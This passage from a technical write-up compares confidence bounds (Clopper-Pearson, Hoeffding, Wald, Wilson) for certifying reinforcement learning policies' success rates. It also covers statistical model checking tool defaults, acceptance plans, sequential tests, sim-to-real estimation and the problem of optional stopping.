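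The Hoeffding bound's disadvantage grows with the number of rollouts. After a perfect record, the Clopper-Pearson bound is below 1 by roughly ln(1/α)/n, so doubling the rollouts halves the gap. The Hoeffding margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. The Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 0.990 after 300 successes in a row, while the Hoeffding bound takes about 15,000.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity with known limits, such as a return between 0 and 1, where the Clopper-Pearson method doesn't apply. It also bounds the average success probability of independent trials whose probabilities differ. Its formula is short and doesn't depend on the number of successes, which makes it convenient in proofs and is probably why reinforcement learning papers mention it so often. But for success counts from a finished test, there is no good reason to prefer it to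 Clopper-Pearson.

### The Wald interval

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, the Wald interval, which treats the success rate as if it followed a normal distribution. Its one-sided version is

L = p̂ − z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 2.326 for 99%. Unlike Hoeffding's, this margin does adapt to the variance, but it uses the variance at the observed rate, not at the true one. If all rollouts succeed, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, the margin disappears, and the lower bound is 1. The formula would then certify, after ten successes or after 300, that the policy never fails.

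A perfect record is likely when a policy is good. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of succeeding in all 300 rollouts, and every perfect record gives a lower bound of 1, which is above the true p of 0.999. For this policy, the nominal 95% bound is correct only 26% of the time.

The problem is smaller when the data include a few failures, but it doesn't go away. For 297 successes, the Wald bound is 0.981. A policy with p = 0.98 gets at least 297 successes 15% of the time, and the bound is then too high.

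Budde and colleagues show the same effect for average rewards. In their example, one run in 1,000 earns a reward of 1,000 and the rest earn nothing, so the true average is 1. A 95% interval computed from 500 runs with the normal approximation contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include the rare outcome. When they don't include it, every reward in the sample is zero, so the interval has zero width and misses the true average.

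### The Wilson interval and average coverage

The Wilson interval corrects the Wald interval's main defect. It also relies on the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at the candidate value of p, so L solves

p̂ − L = z × √(L(1 − L)/n).

When every rollout succeeds, the solution is L = n/(n + z²). With 300 rollouts at 95% confidence, this gives 0.991, which is sensible but slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound.

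The next table compares all four methods at 95% confidence. The last two columns give the probability of a false bound, one that lies above the true p, from 300 rollouts for two values of p. A sound method keeps this probability at or below 5%. Each probability is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all success counts from 0 to 300 whose bound lies above p, so no simulation is needed.

| Method | 300/300 | 297/300 | 264/300 | False if p = 0.98 | False if p = 0.99 |
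|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.849 | 14.9% | 19.8% |
| Wilson | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.846 | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.845 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Hoeffding | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.809 | 0% | 0% |

The Wilson bound is above 5% at one of these values and just below 5% at the other. This is typical of a family of methods that also includes the Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues explain that these methods offer at best average coverage, meaning that they would be right at the stated confidence level if p were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a particular p, coverage may be higher or lower. Training pushes the success probability towards 1, so a tester who examines only well-trained policies gets the method's coverage near 1 rather than its average coverage.

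A modified version, the Wilson interval with continuity correction, widens the interval a little to make up for this. Meggendorfer and two colleagues list it among the valid methods, but Budde and colleagues, a team that includes all three, class it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Estimates for subtask policies normally combine a high confidence level with p close to 1, so the correction doesn't make the method safe here.

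The plain Wilson interval is still a reasonable choice for descriptive reports. When a paper lists the success rates of twenty policies and nobody will build a guarantee on them, readers mainly want error bars whose coverage is close to the stated level. Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than that level requires, and Wilson intervals come closer to it on average. Agresti and Coull argued along these lines in *Approximate Is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (1998). The choice makes little difference at the sample sizes discussed here. For 297 successes in 300 rollouts, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.971 to 0.997 with Wilson and from 0.971 to 0.998 with Clopper-Pearson.

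The argument changes when a later calculation combines several bounds. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, for an agent whose neural network sometimes misreads its surroundings. They compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible reading in each state, and their safety guarantee requires all of these intervals to be correct at once. They limit the chance that any interval is wrong by adding up the intervals' error probabilities. The sum is a valid limit only if each interval's true error probability is no higher than its stated one, so they chose Clopper-Pearson over Wilson and accepted a shield that blocks somewhat more actions than necessary.

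A claim about a chain of subtasks has the same structure. If one bound has a 6% chance of being false where the calculation allows for 5%, the total chance of error is wrong, even if the bound's coverage is right on average over all conceivable values of p. A standard correction can't fix the Wilson bound, because whether it is too high or too low depends on the success count, the number of rollouts and the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the Wilson bound for 300 successes in 300 rollouts is 0.982, which is lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.985. Using Clopper-Pearson lowers the 95% bounds above by about a thousandth, and the tester doesn't have to check each case.

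Bayesian methods are an alternative, but they support a different kind of claim. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and update it with the data. Meggendorfer and colleagues chose not to use them because no prior is better justified than another in a general setting. This objection no longer applies if the tester and the person relying on the claim agree on a prior, perhaps one based on many similar policies.

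### Statistical model checking

Researchers in model checking, a branch of computer science, have long worked on the same problem. Model checking determines whether a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property, for instance that a network protocol delivers every message. If the system behaves randomly, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the property holds. It does this by working through the states of the model, which is often impractical because each added component multiplies the number of states.

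Statistical model checking avoids the problem by simulating many random runs. A program checks whether each run satisfies the property, then reports either an estimate with a confidence interval or the result of a statistical test. It only needs to store the current run, so the size of the state space doesn't matter. Budde and colleagues trace the approach to two papers. Younes and Simmons proposed it in 2002 using acceptance sampling, an industrial quality control technique for deciding whether a probability lies above a threshold. Hérault and colleagues followed in 2004 with a method that estimates the probability itself.

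Testing a subtask is a case of statistical model checking. The frozen policy and its simulator form the random system, and the property to check is the subtask's definition of success. The gridworld labyrinth is small enough that an ordinary probabilistic model checker could compute the success probability from every entry state without statistical error. The version with a rolling ball has infinitely many states, so sampling is the usual choice.

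Researchers have adapted the field's tools to neural networks. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues introduced in 2022. A formal model represents the system, and the neural network supplies the action at each decision. This method treats the network as a black box, but it requires someone to write such a model, and few reinforcement learning projects have one. *PyDSMC*, a tool by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, removes this requirement by connecting to Gymnasium, the programming interface that most reinforcement learning environments already use.

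### What the tools compute by default

Users of such a tool will probably accept its default method, and many defaults are poor. Budde and colleagues compared the methods and then surveyed the tools.

The comparison used exact coverage for 50 runs at 90% confidence. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p. Hoeffding's bound for success counts, usually called the Okamoto bound in this field, kept coverage above 98% throughout, so its intervals were much wider than necessary. Clopper-Pearson kept coverage above 90% with much narrower intervals.

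They also calculated how many runs each method needs for an interval of ±0.01 at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound needs 18,445, and Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, with the worst case at a success rate of one half. At a success rate of 0.99, 9,701 runs would give a Clopper-Pearson interval of about ±0.002, while the Okamoto margin doesn't depend on the success rate. For policies with high success rates, Clopper-Pearson therefore needs fewer than half as many runs as the Okamoto bound to reach the same margin.

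The two versions of the tool survey differ on the default interval in modes, the survey team's own tool. The table in the extended version lists the continuity-corrected Wilson interval as the new default, although the text names Clopper-Pearson. The table in the conference proceedings (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) lists Clopper-Pearson for release 3.1.281, and a footnote explains that release 3.1.273, which the team used for its experiments, still had the Wilson default. The proceedings version also reverses two inequalities in the derivation of the Okamoto bound, which the extended version corrects.

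These are the defaults for estimating a probability from a fixed number of runs:

| Default method | Tools | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Cosmos, Uppaal SMC, modes 3.1.281 | yes |
| Okamoto | C-SMC, Plasma Lab, modes 3.1.265 | yes, but needs many runs |
| Normal approximation (Wald) | Sbip | no |
| Student's t | Prism | no |
| Wilson without continuity correction | Fig | no |

Three of the eight tools had an unsound default, counting the tool modes once, by its older release. When the user specifies a precision and the tool decides how many runs to make, eight of ten tools had a default without a proven guarantee. Two of these eight used a method by Chen that never fell short in the tests, so the lack of a proof may be its only flaw. Most of the others checked an interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This makes even Clopper-Pearson unsound, because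 the data that produce a narrow interval early are not a typical sample. Methods that permit early stopping, such as confidence sequences, must be constructed differently.

The shortfall also appears on realistic models. Budde and colleagues repeated each analysis of 44 benchmark problems about average rewards 5,000 times, with 1,000 runs at 95% confidence. The normal approximation's coverage was below 95% by a statistically significant amount on 10 of the 44 problems, though many users would tolerate the worst value, 90.8%. The common Chow-Robbins stopping rule fell significantly short on 16 problems, and on one of them its intervals were correct only 72% of the time.

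That rule is the default in MultiVeStA, a tool still in active use. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied MultiVeStA to a simulated population in which a large language model controlled one of the agents, and asked for an interval no wider than 0.1 at 95% confidence. The tool needed only 20 simulations, which took about two and a half hours, compared with two seconds for the version without the language model. The estimated quantity varied little between runs, so a small sample may well have been enough. For success counts, a small observed variance would be much weaker evidence that the sample is large enough. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all of its first 20 rollouts, and the estimated width would then be zero.

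Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for all probability estimates and say the Okamoto bound "should not be used for estimating probabilities". If the user specifies a precision, the tool can calculate the required number of runs in advance by assuming the worst case, a success rate of one half. Their advice does not depend on how the system works internally, so it also applies to learned policies.

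A tester can identify which method a program uses by entering a perfect record, such as 300 successes in 300 rollouts. The lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval should then be 0.988, the Clopper-Pearson value. A limit of 0.922 indicates the Okamoto bound, and 0.987 indicates the plain Wilson interval. If the program returns 1.000, it uses the Wald interval or Student's t, and its output can't support a guarantee.

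## Choosing the number of rollouts and deciding whether a subtask passes

A tester can also use the Clopper-Pearson formula before the test, to find out how many rollouts a claim will take. After n successes in n rollouts, the lower bound L is α^(1/n), and it has to reach the required probability r. The smallest number of rollouts that can support the claim is therefore

n = ln α / ln r,

rounded up to a whole number. This is a zero-failure test, because the policy passes only if every rollout succeeds. For r = 0.99 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 rollouts. A policy with a success probability of exactly 0.99 has a 4.95% chance of getting through all of them, and a worse policy has a smaller chance.

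| Required probability r | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 | 66 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 | 135 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 | 688 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 1,497,867 |

At 95% confidence, n is about 3 divided by the allowed failure rate, 1 − r. Raising the confidence to 99.9% multiplies n by only 2.3, while cutting the allowed failure rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. Plain counting becomes impractical for failure rates much below 1 in 1,000.

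The labyrinth study used 300 rollouts per subtask, one more than the minimum for r = 0.99, so a single failure would keep a subtask from passing.

The last column shows how many rollouts without a failure the Hoeffding bound requires for the same claim. A policy with a true success probability of 0.999 would have about a three in ten million chance of completing 14,979 rollouts without a failure. The Hoeffding bound can also support the claim when some rollouts fail, but only after even more rollouts. A policy with p = 0.995 would need about 60,000 rollouts for an even chance of passing.

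### Plans that allow failures

A zero-failure test is the shortest test for a given claim, but one unlucky rollout ruins it. An acceptance plan allows up to c failures in n rollouts. It is sound if a policy with success probability r has at most an α chance of passing:

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − r)^j × r^(n − j) ≤ α, where j runs from 0 to c.

A short program can find the smallest n for each c. For r = 0.99 at 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 rollouts to allow no failures, 473 to allow one and 628 to allow two. Records of 299 out of 299, 472 out of 473 and 626 out of 628 all have a Clopper-Pearson lower bound just above 0.99, so they support the same claim.

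If a tester starts with the 299-rollout plan, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 rollouts, the guarantee no longer holds. A policy with p = 0.99 then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Power

The confidence level limits how often an inadequate policy passes. Power is the chance that an adequate policy passes, and it depends on how far its true success probability lies above the requirement. The table gives the chance of passing under each of four plans for r = 0.99 at 95% confidence.

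| Plan | p = 0.99 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.998 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 rollouts, no failures | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 rollouts, at most 1 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 rollouts, at most 2 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 1,941 rollouts, at most 12 | 5% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A policy with p = 0.995 fails only half as often as the requirement allows, yet it passes the 299-rollout test just 22% of the time. A tester who runs only the minimum number of rollouts will therefore reject most policies of this quality and learn little about them from the result.

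To choose a plan with adequate power, the tester needs two more numbers. One is a design rate d, a success probability above r that the policy plausibly has. The other is β, the acceptable chance of turning away a policy that is this good. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with c = 0 and find the smallest n that keeps the chance of passing at p = r to at most α.
2. Compute the chance that a policy with p = d passes this plan.
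3. If that chance is at least 1 − β, use the plan. Otherwise, raise c by one and repeat.

For r = 0.99, d = 0.995, α = 5% and β = 20%, the procedure stops at 1,941 rollouts with up to 12 failures. Lowering β to 5% raises this to 3,137 rollouts with up to 22 failures. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, an overview of the field, call such a pair of numbers a single sampling plan. They note that the smallest plan has no closed formula except in special cases, and cite a binary search by Younes that finds one approximately. For a first estimate, the normal approximation is good enough:

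n ≈ ((z_α × √(r(1 − r)) + z_β × √(d(1 − d))) / (d − r))²,

where z is 1.645 for an error of 5% and 0.842 for 20%. For the example with β = 20%, it gives 1,990, close to the exact 1,941.

The required number of rollouts rises sharply as the gap d − r shrinks, because the gap appears squared in the denominator. With β at 20% and r still at 0.99, a policy with p = 0.999 needs the 473-rollout plan, one with p = 0.998 needs the 628-rollout plan, and one with p = 0.992 needs roughly 14,000 rollouts. Training a policy further can therefore take less work than testing it more. For example, raising its success probability from 0.995 to 0.998 cuts the test from 1,941 rollouts to 628.

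The tester doesn't know the true success probability but can use a pilot run to choose a design rate. The chosen plan keeps its full confidence level if the tester discards the pilot results and uses fresh rollouts. Budde and colleagues describe a related two-step method for intervals of a set width. The first step uses part of the allowed error probability to compute a rough interval. The second plans the main test for whichever success probability in that interval requires the most rollouts.

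Published sample sizes are often for comparing two policies, which takes more rollouts than testing one policy against a fixed requirement. *Physical AI* calculates that telling success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 apart takes about 356 rollouts of each policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. Showing that one policy with p = 0.7 exceeds a requirement of 0.6 takes only about 140 in total, because the requirement has no sampling error and the test is one-sided.

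### Pass, fail or undecided

A policy that misses its acceptance plan has not shown that it is inadequate. Most policies with p = 0.995 miss the 299-rollout plan for r = 0.99. To declare that a policy falls short of r, the tester needs an upper confidence bound U that lies below r. Rossi, Hnich and colleagues (2011), in *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming*, give the Clopper-Pearson formulas for both one-sided limits. In the notation used here, with k successes in n rollouts, the upper one is

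U = the (1 − α)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

If every rollout succeeds, U is 1. The two bounds lead to three verdicts:

- **Pass:** L is at least r.
- **Fail:** U is below r.
- **Undecided:** r lies above L but not above U.

With 300 rollouts, r = 0.99 and 95% confidence, a policy passes with no failures and fails with seven or more. With one to six failures, the result is undecided. The earlier record of 297 successes falls in this range, with bounds of 0.974 and 0.997. The lava room's 264 successes give an upper bound of 0.910, below the required 0.97, so the tester can declare that policy incapable.

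If only the verdict is reported, each bound can use the full α. A false pass is possible only if p is below r, and a false fail only if p is at least r, so the two errors can't both be possible for the same policy. A tester who reports L and U together as an interval has to add their error probabilities.

After a fail, the planner in a compositional system can lower its estimate for the subtask and look for another route, as it did with the lava room. After an undecided result, changing the route may throw away a good policy, so a larger test on fresh rollouts, planned for adequate power, would be more informative. If repeated tests of a policy are undecided, its success probability is probably close to r, and further training may take less effort than running enough rollouts to reach a verdict.

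### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A fixed plan uses about as many rollouts on an excellent policy as on a borderline one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks the evidence after every rollout and stops when it is strong enough to pass or fail the policy. For example, the test can be set up to pass a policy with p = 0.995 and fail one with p = 0.98, with a 5% error allowed in each case.

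1. Start with a ratio of 1. It measures how much more probable the results are if p = 0.995 than if p = 0.98.
2. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.
4. Stop with a pass if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and with a fail if it drops to 1/19. Otherwise, run another rollout.

If every rollout succeeds, the ratio passes 19 at the 194th. One failure divides the ratio by four, and it takes about 91 further successes to make up for that. The tester can therefore write down the stopping points in advance:

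| Failures so far | Pass at this many successes | Fail if the latest failure comes after at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 286 | – |
| 2 | 377 | – |
| 3 | 468 | 79 successes |
| 4 | 559 | 171 successes |
| 5 | 651 | 262 successes |

A policy that fails on rollouts 100 and 250 and succeeds on all the others passes at rollout 379, with 377 successes.

The smallest fixed plan with the same two error rates takes 523 rollouts and allows five failures. The sequential test needs about 335 on average if p = 0.995 and about 250 if p = 0.98. If p = 0.98, a tester can get part of that saving with the fixed plan by stopping at the sixth failure, which reduces the average to just under 300 rollouts.

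Wald's thresholds are approximations. Legay and Delahaye explain that the two error rates together cannot exceed their intended sum, but one of them can exceed its own limit. Here, a policy with p = 0.98 passes about 5.1% of the time, slightly above the 5% limit, while one with p = 0.995 fails only about 3% of the time. Raising the upper threshold from 19 to 1/α = 20 guarantees a false-pass rate of at most 5%, but a flawless run then needs four more successes to pass. Legay and Delahaye's overview also prints the two acceptance rules the wrong way round, so anyone programming the test from it needs to swap them.

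### What the indifference region means

The range between 0.98 and 0.995 is the test's indifference region, where either verdict counts as acceptable. For example, a policy with p = 0.989 passes slightly more than half the time. The test limits the error rates only outside this region, so a pass supports the claim that p is above 0.98, but not that it is as high as 0.99 or 0.995.

Legay and Delahaye center the indifference region on the threshold. That suits a decision in which both errors are equally bad, but a guaranteed lower bound requires the lower edge to equal r. If r = 0.99 and the upper edge stays at 0.995, a policy with no failures needs 585 successes to pass, nearly twice as many as in the zero-failure test, and each failure adds about 138 to that number. However, a policy can still pass after a failure, so one with p = 0.995 passes at least about 95% of the time, compared with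 22% under the zero-failure test.

*A New Framework of Multistage Hypothesis Tests* (2008) advises making the region so narrow that a wrong decision inside it would not matter in practice. But a narrower region makes the test longer, because the two hypotheses are harder to tell apart. The same paper criticises Wald's test for being most efficient only at the two edges of the region and for having no fixed maximum length. For a policy in the middle of the region, the average length is close to that of the fixed plan, and individual tests can run much longer. The tester can set a maximum in advance and treat a test that reaches it as undecided. This cannot raise the false-pass rate, because it only removes chances to pass.

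*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) replaces the ratio in Wald's test with confidence limits. Testing stops when a limit crosses an edge of the indifference region, and the method adjusts the limits to give the intended error rates at both edges. The adjustment is necessary because testing can stop early. For the same reason, a tester cannot apply the ordinary Clopper-Pearson formula to the final counts from Wald's test.

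### Getting the most from fifty rollouts

On hardware, even 299 rollouts may be too many. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for computing the tightest lower bound that a small number of robot trials can support. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds it to the success count, k. The resulting bound lies between the Clopper-Pearson lower bounds for k and k + 1 successes. No other valid lower bound has a smaller average shortfall below the true p.

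A policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 with other objects. Neither setting appeared in its training. The lower bounds at 95% confidence were 0.035 and 0.641. The Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.028 for four successes and 0.040 for five, so the added random number raised the first bound by about as much as half a success would.

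If a user required a success rate of 60%, the second setting would pass. Vincent and colleagues conclude only that they cannot claim the first is suitable, but the data show that the policy fails the requirement there, because the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for 4 successes in 50 is 0.174.

The randomised method improves on Clopper-Pearson, but when every rollout succeeds, it returns a lower bound of 1 if the random number exceeds 0.95. For one flawless record in twenty, it would therefore certify that the policy never fails, whether the tester had run ten rollouts or a thousand. The method remains valid, but this is another reason to avoid randomised bounds in a safety case.

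The paper's planning method is useful with either bound. It suits a tester who wants to know how good a policy is and has no particular r in mind. The tester chooses a confidence level and a maximum expected shortage, and a program finds the smallest number of rollouts that achieves both. The maximum expected shortage is the average amount by which the bound falls below p, at the worst possible p. For 50 rollouts at 95% confidence, it is 0.118. This worst case is too pessimistic for reliable policies. If p = 0.99, the Clopper-Pearson bound from 50 rollouts falls short by only about 0.06 on average.

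### Combining simulated and real rollouts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use cheap simulated rollouts to sharpen an estimate of real performance, while real trials correct the simulator's errors. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, does this with pairs. The tester recreates each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same position, and also runs many trials in simulation only. The estimate of real performance is

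average simulated score over all trials + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

The second term, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores. The simulator therefore has to predict which trials go well, and matching the overall success rate is not enough.

The experiments used a robot arm that picked up and placed toy objects, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired real and simulated trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. When the second policy started only from its three easier positions, the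 correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials.

*Sim2Val*, a similar method, comes with a formula for the possible saving. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, scale the simulated results before they subtract them, so that a weak simulator gets little weight. With n pairs, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ² × k / (n + k)

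times that of the real trials alone. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the real trials and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. In a driving test with an almost perfect simulator, the variance from 138 real samples matched what 807 would have given without simulation. The quantity was the average closest distance to another vehicle, not a success probability.

On a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict real results from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that they would have needed 38% more real tests without simulation, but this figure leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the model. The variance fell by about 6%.

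These savings are harder to get for a highly reliable subtask. If a policy fails 1% of the time in both reality and simulation, a correlation of 0.5 means half the real failures also occur in the matching simulated trials. Even a 25% saving would only cut the 299 real rollouts needed for r = 0.99 to about 224.

The guarantees also differ in strength. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of independently drawn trials. Sim2Val estimates the variance from the data, so its interval, like the Wald interval, has zero width when every trial succeeds. In SureSim's simulated comparison, intervals of this type fell short of their stated coverage in some settings.

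Pairing is often impossible, for instance when nobody recorded the exact starting positions of the real trials. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces pairing with a neural network that predicts the real result from a description of the situation. The network can learn from simulations, older policies or other robots. Separate real trials then correct its errors, so a poor network makes the estimate less precise but not biased. The method reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. It still needs situations from the real deployment distribution for both the predictions and the correction, and its intervals reach their stated confidence only as the sample grows.

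### Simulators as betting advice

A newer approach uses simulators only to choose bets. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) used these bets to weight real results into a better estimate, but gave no confidence interval. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) added a confidence interval.

Their method tests every candidate μ for the true success probability by betting against it. The wealth for each candidate starts at 1. Before each real rollout, the method sets a stake λ, and the result y (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ). If μ is the true value, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. The method therefore rejects every candidate whose wealth reaches 1/α, and the remaining candidates form the confidence interval.

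Wald's test is a special case. A constant stake of 0.765 against the candidate 0.98 multiplies the wealth by 1.0153 after a success and by 0.25 after a failure, as in the example above. Chen and Weng instead set the stake from a bank of simulators and give more weight to those that turn out to predict the real results best. The interval is valid as long as each stake is fixed before the result is known, so bad simulators widen it but don't invalidate it. The method needs no pairing, and the tester may stop at any time.

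In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), the same two researchers tested the method on artificial data and on results from three robots. Its intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, falling to about 32% narrower with up to 30 real trials and 10% with up to ten. The conventional methods they describe include Hoeffding's inequality and an empirical Bernstein bound, but not Clopper-Pearson, which is much harder to beat for success counts near 1.

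Their stake formula also works better for moderate success rates than for high ones. For a simulator that correctly predicts p = 0.995, the unscaled formula gives a stake of 2.9 against the candidate value 0.98. The method caps the stake at just over 1, where a single failure loses almost all the wealth. The interval stays valid, but to come close to Wald's test, the tester would need to reduce the stakes to about a quarter of the formula's values.

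Recording more than success or failure can also reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies sequential testing to these richer scores when comparing robot policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case where establishing a difference between two policies took 80 trials using successes and failures, but only 18 using a continuous score. Richer scores help a team decide which of two policies to keep, but they don't establish that the chosen one meets r, because a score with partial credit, like a return, is not a success probability.

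## Re-testing during training, stopping early and selecting checkpoints

An acceptance plan limits the chance of a false pass when a tester runs one test on one frozen policy. But a tester may keep adding rollouts to a frozen policy until its lower bound reaches the requirement. A training loop may change the policy, test it again and stop after the first good result. A team may also test several checkpoints (copies of the network from different points in training) and keep the one with the best score. In all three cases, there are several chances to pass by luck, so the final result does not have the 95% confidence of a single test.

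### Adding rollouts until the bound passes

Suppose the requirement is r = 0.99 and the policy's true success probability is just below it. The tester updates the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound after every rollout and stops as soon as the bound reaches 0.99. The policy has another chance to pass at the end of each acceptance plan, at 299, 473, 628 rollouts and so on. By the seventh, at 1,182 rollouts, the chance of a false pass has grown from 5% to 13.6%.

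If the tester keeps testing indefinitely, the chance that a bound allowing for a fixed number of standard errors will be wrong at some point approaches 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed success rate and p, measured in standard errors, keeps reaching new extremes, although ever more slowly, and eventually exceeds any fixed number. Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping.

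A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time and for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines one as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that simultaneously contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval has its 1 − α guarantee only at a single sample size fixed in advance. The tester can also report the highest lower bound so far, because all the bounds in a confidence sequence hold at once.

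The simplest way to build one is to spend the error budget over a fixed list of sample sizes, called a grid. At the j-th size, the tester computes an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound with an error of α/(j(j + 1)). Since 1/(j(j + 1)) = 1/j − 1/(j + 1), these errors never add up to more than α, however long the list is. For r = 0.99 and α = 5%, a grid that doubles each time gives this schedule:

| Look | Rollouts so far | Error for this look | Failures allowed |
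|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.83% | 1 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 0.42% | 6 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 0.25% | 16 |

The error allowed across the four looks totals 4%, but the actual chance of a false pass is below 2.5%. It is lower partly because the failure limits are whole numbers and partly because the looks share many of their rollouts.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a tester halves the error at every look and spaces the looks evenly, the interval width does not converge to zero. Errors that fall more slowly, like those in the table, avoid this. A tester can also use the same reduced error at every look. Budde and colleagues describe a method by Frey that calculates this error exactly, but the calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 rollouts.

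### The same test with bets

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) build confidence sequences from bets like those in Chen and Weng's sim-to-real method. Each sequence excludes a candidate value of p once the wealth from betting against it reaches 1/α. For the true value, this wealth is called a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 1/α would on average end with more than the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

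Wald's sequential probability ratio test bets on a single alternative. A tester who doesn't know how good the policy is can divide the starting wealth among several. For example, to test the candidate 0.99, they could put half on 0.995 and half on 0.999:

- After a success, multiply the first half by 0.995/0.99 (about 1.0051) and the second by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.0091).
- After a failure, multiply the first half by 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 and the second by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.
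- Pass the policy when the total reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

Here is a run in which only rollout 200 fails:

| Rollouts | Failures | Bet on 0.995 | Bet on 0.999 | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 199 | 0 | 1.36 | 3.03 | 4.39 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 473 | 1 | 2.70 | 3.58 | 6.28 |
| 626 | 1 | 5.83 | 14.30 | 20.13 |

With one failure, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 0.99 at rollout 473, but the policy doesn't pass the betting test until rollout 626. With no failures, the betting test takes 387 rollouts and the Clopper-Pearson bound 299. With two, they take 852 and 628. Being able to stop at any time therefore takes about a third more rollouts than a fixed plan with the same number of failures.

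The number of rollouts needed depends on where the tester places the bets. One method that Kueffner and colleagues test spreads them evenly over all values from 0 to 1. It excludes a candidate q once (n + 1) × P(k successes if p = q) is at most α. Excluding 0.99 this way takes 984 rollouts without a failure, because most of the wealth starts on values far below it. Any placement is valid if the tester chooses it before the rollouts, so it makes sense to concentrate the bets on success probabilities that a well-trained policy might have.

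### Reused confidence in model checking

Kueffner and colleagues argue that most earlier work on one kind of statistical model checking does not account for optional stopping. This work estimates the highest probability of reaching a goal in a decision process with unknown transition probabilities. The usual procedure samples some runs, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and solves the resulting model for lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. If the bounds are more than a chosen distance ε apart, it collects more samples and repeats these steps. Six of the seven procedures that Kueffner and colleagues list use the whole error budget in every repetition.

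In these procedures, which interval is last depends on the data, so the last interval can be more likely to be wrong than one computed at a fixed sample size. The proofs nevertheless assume that only the last interval matters, because the earlier ones are never part of the answer.

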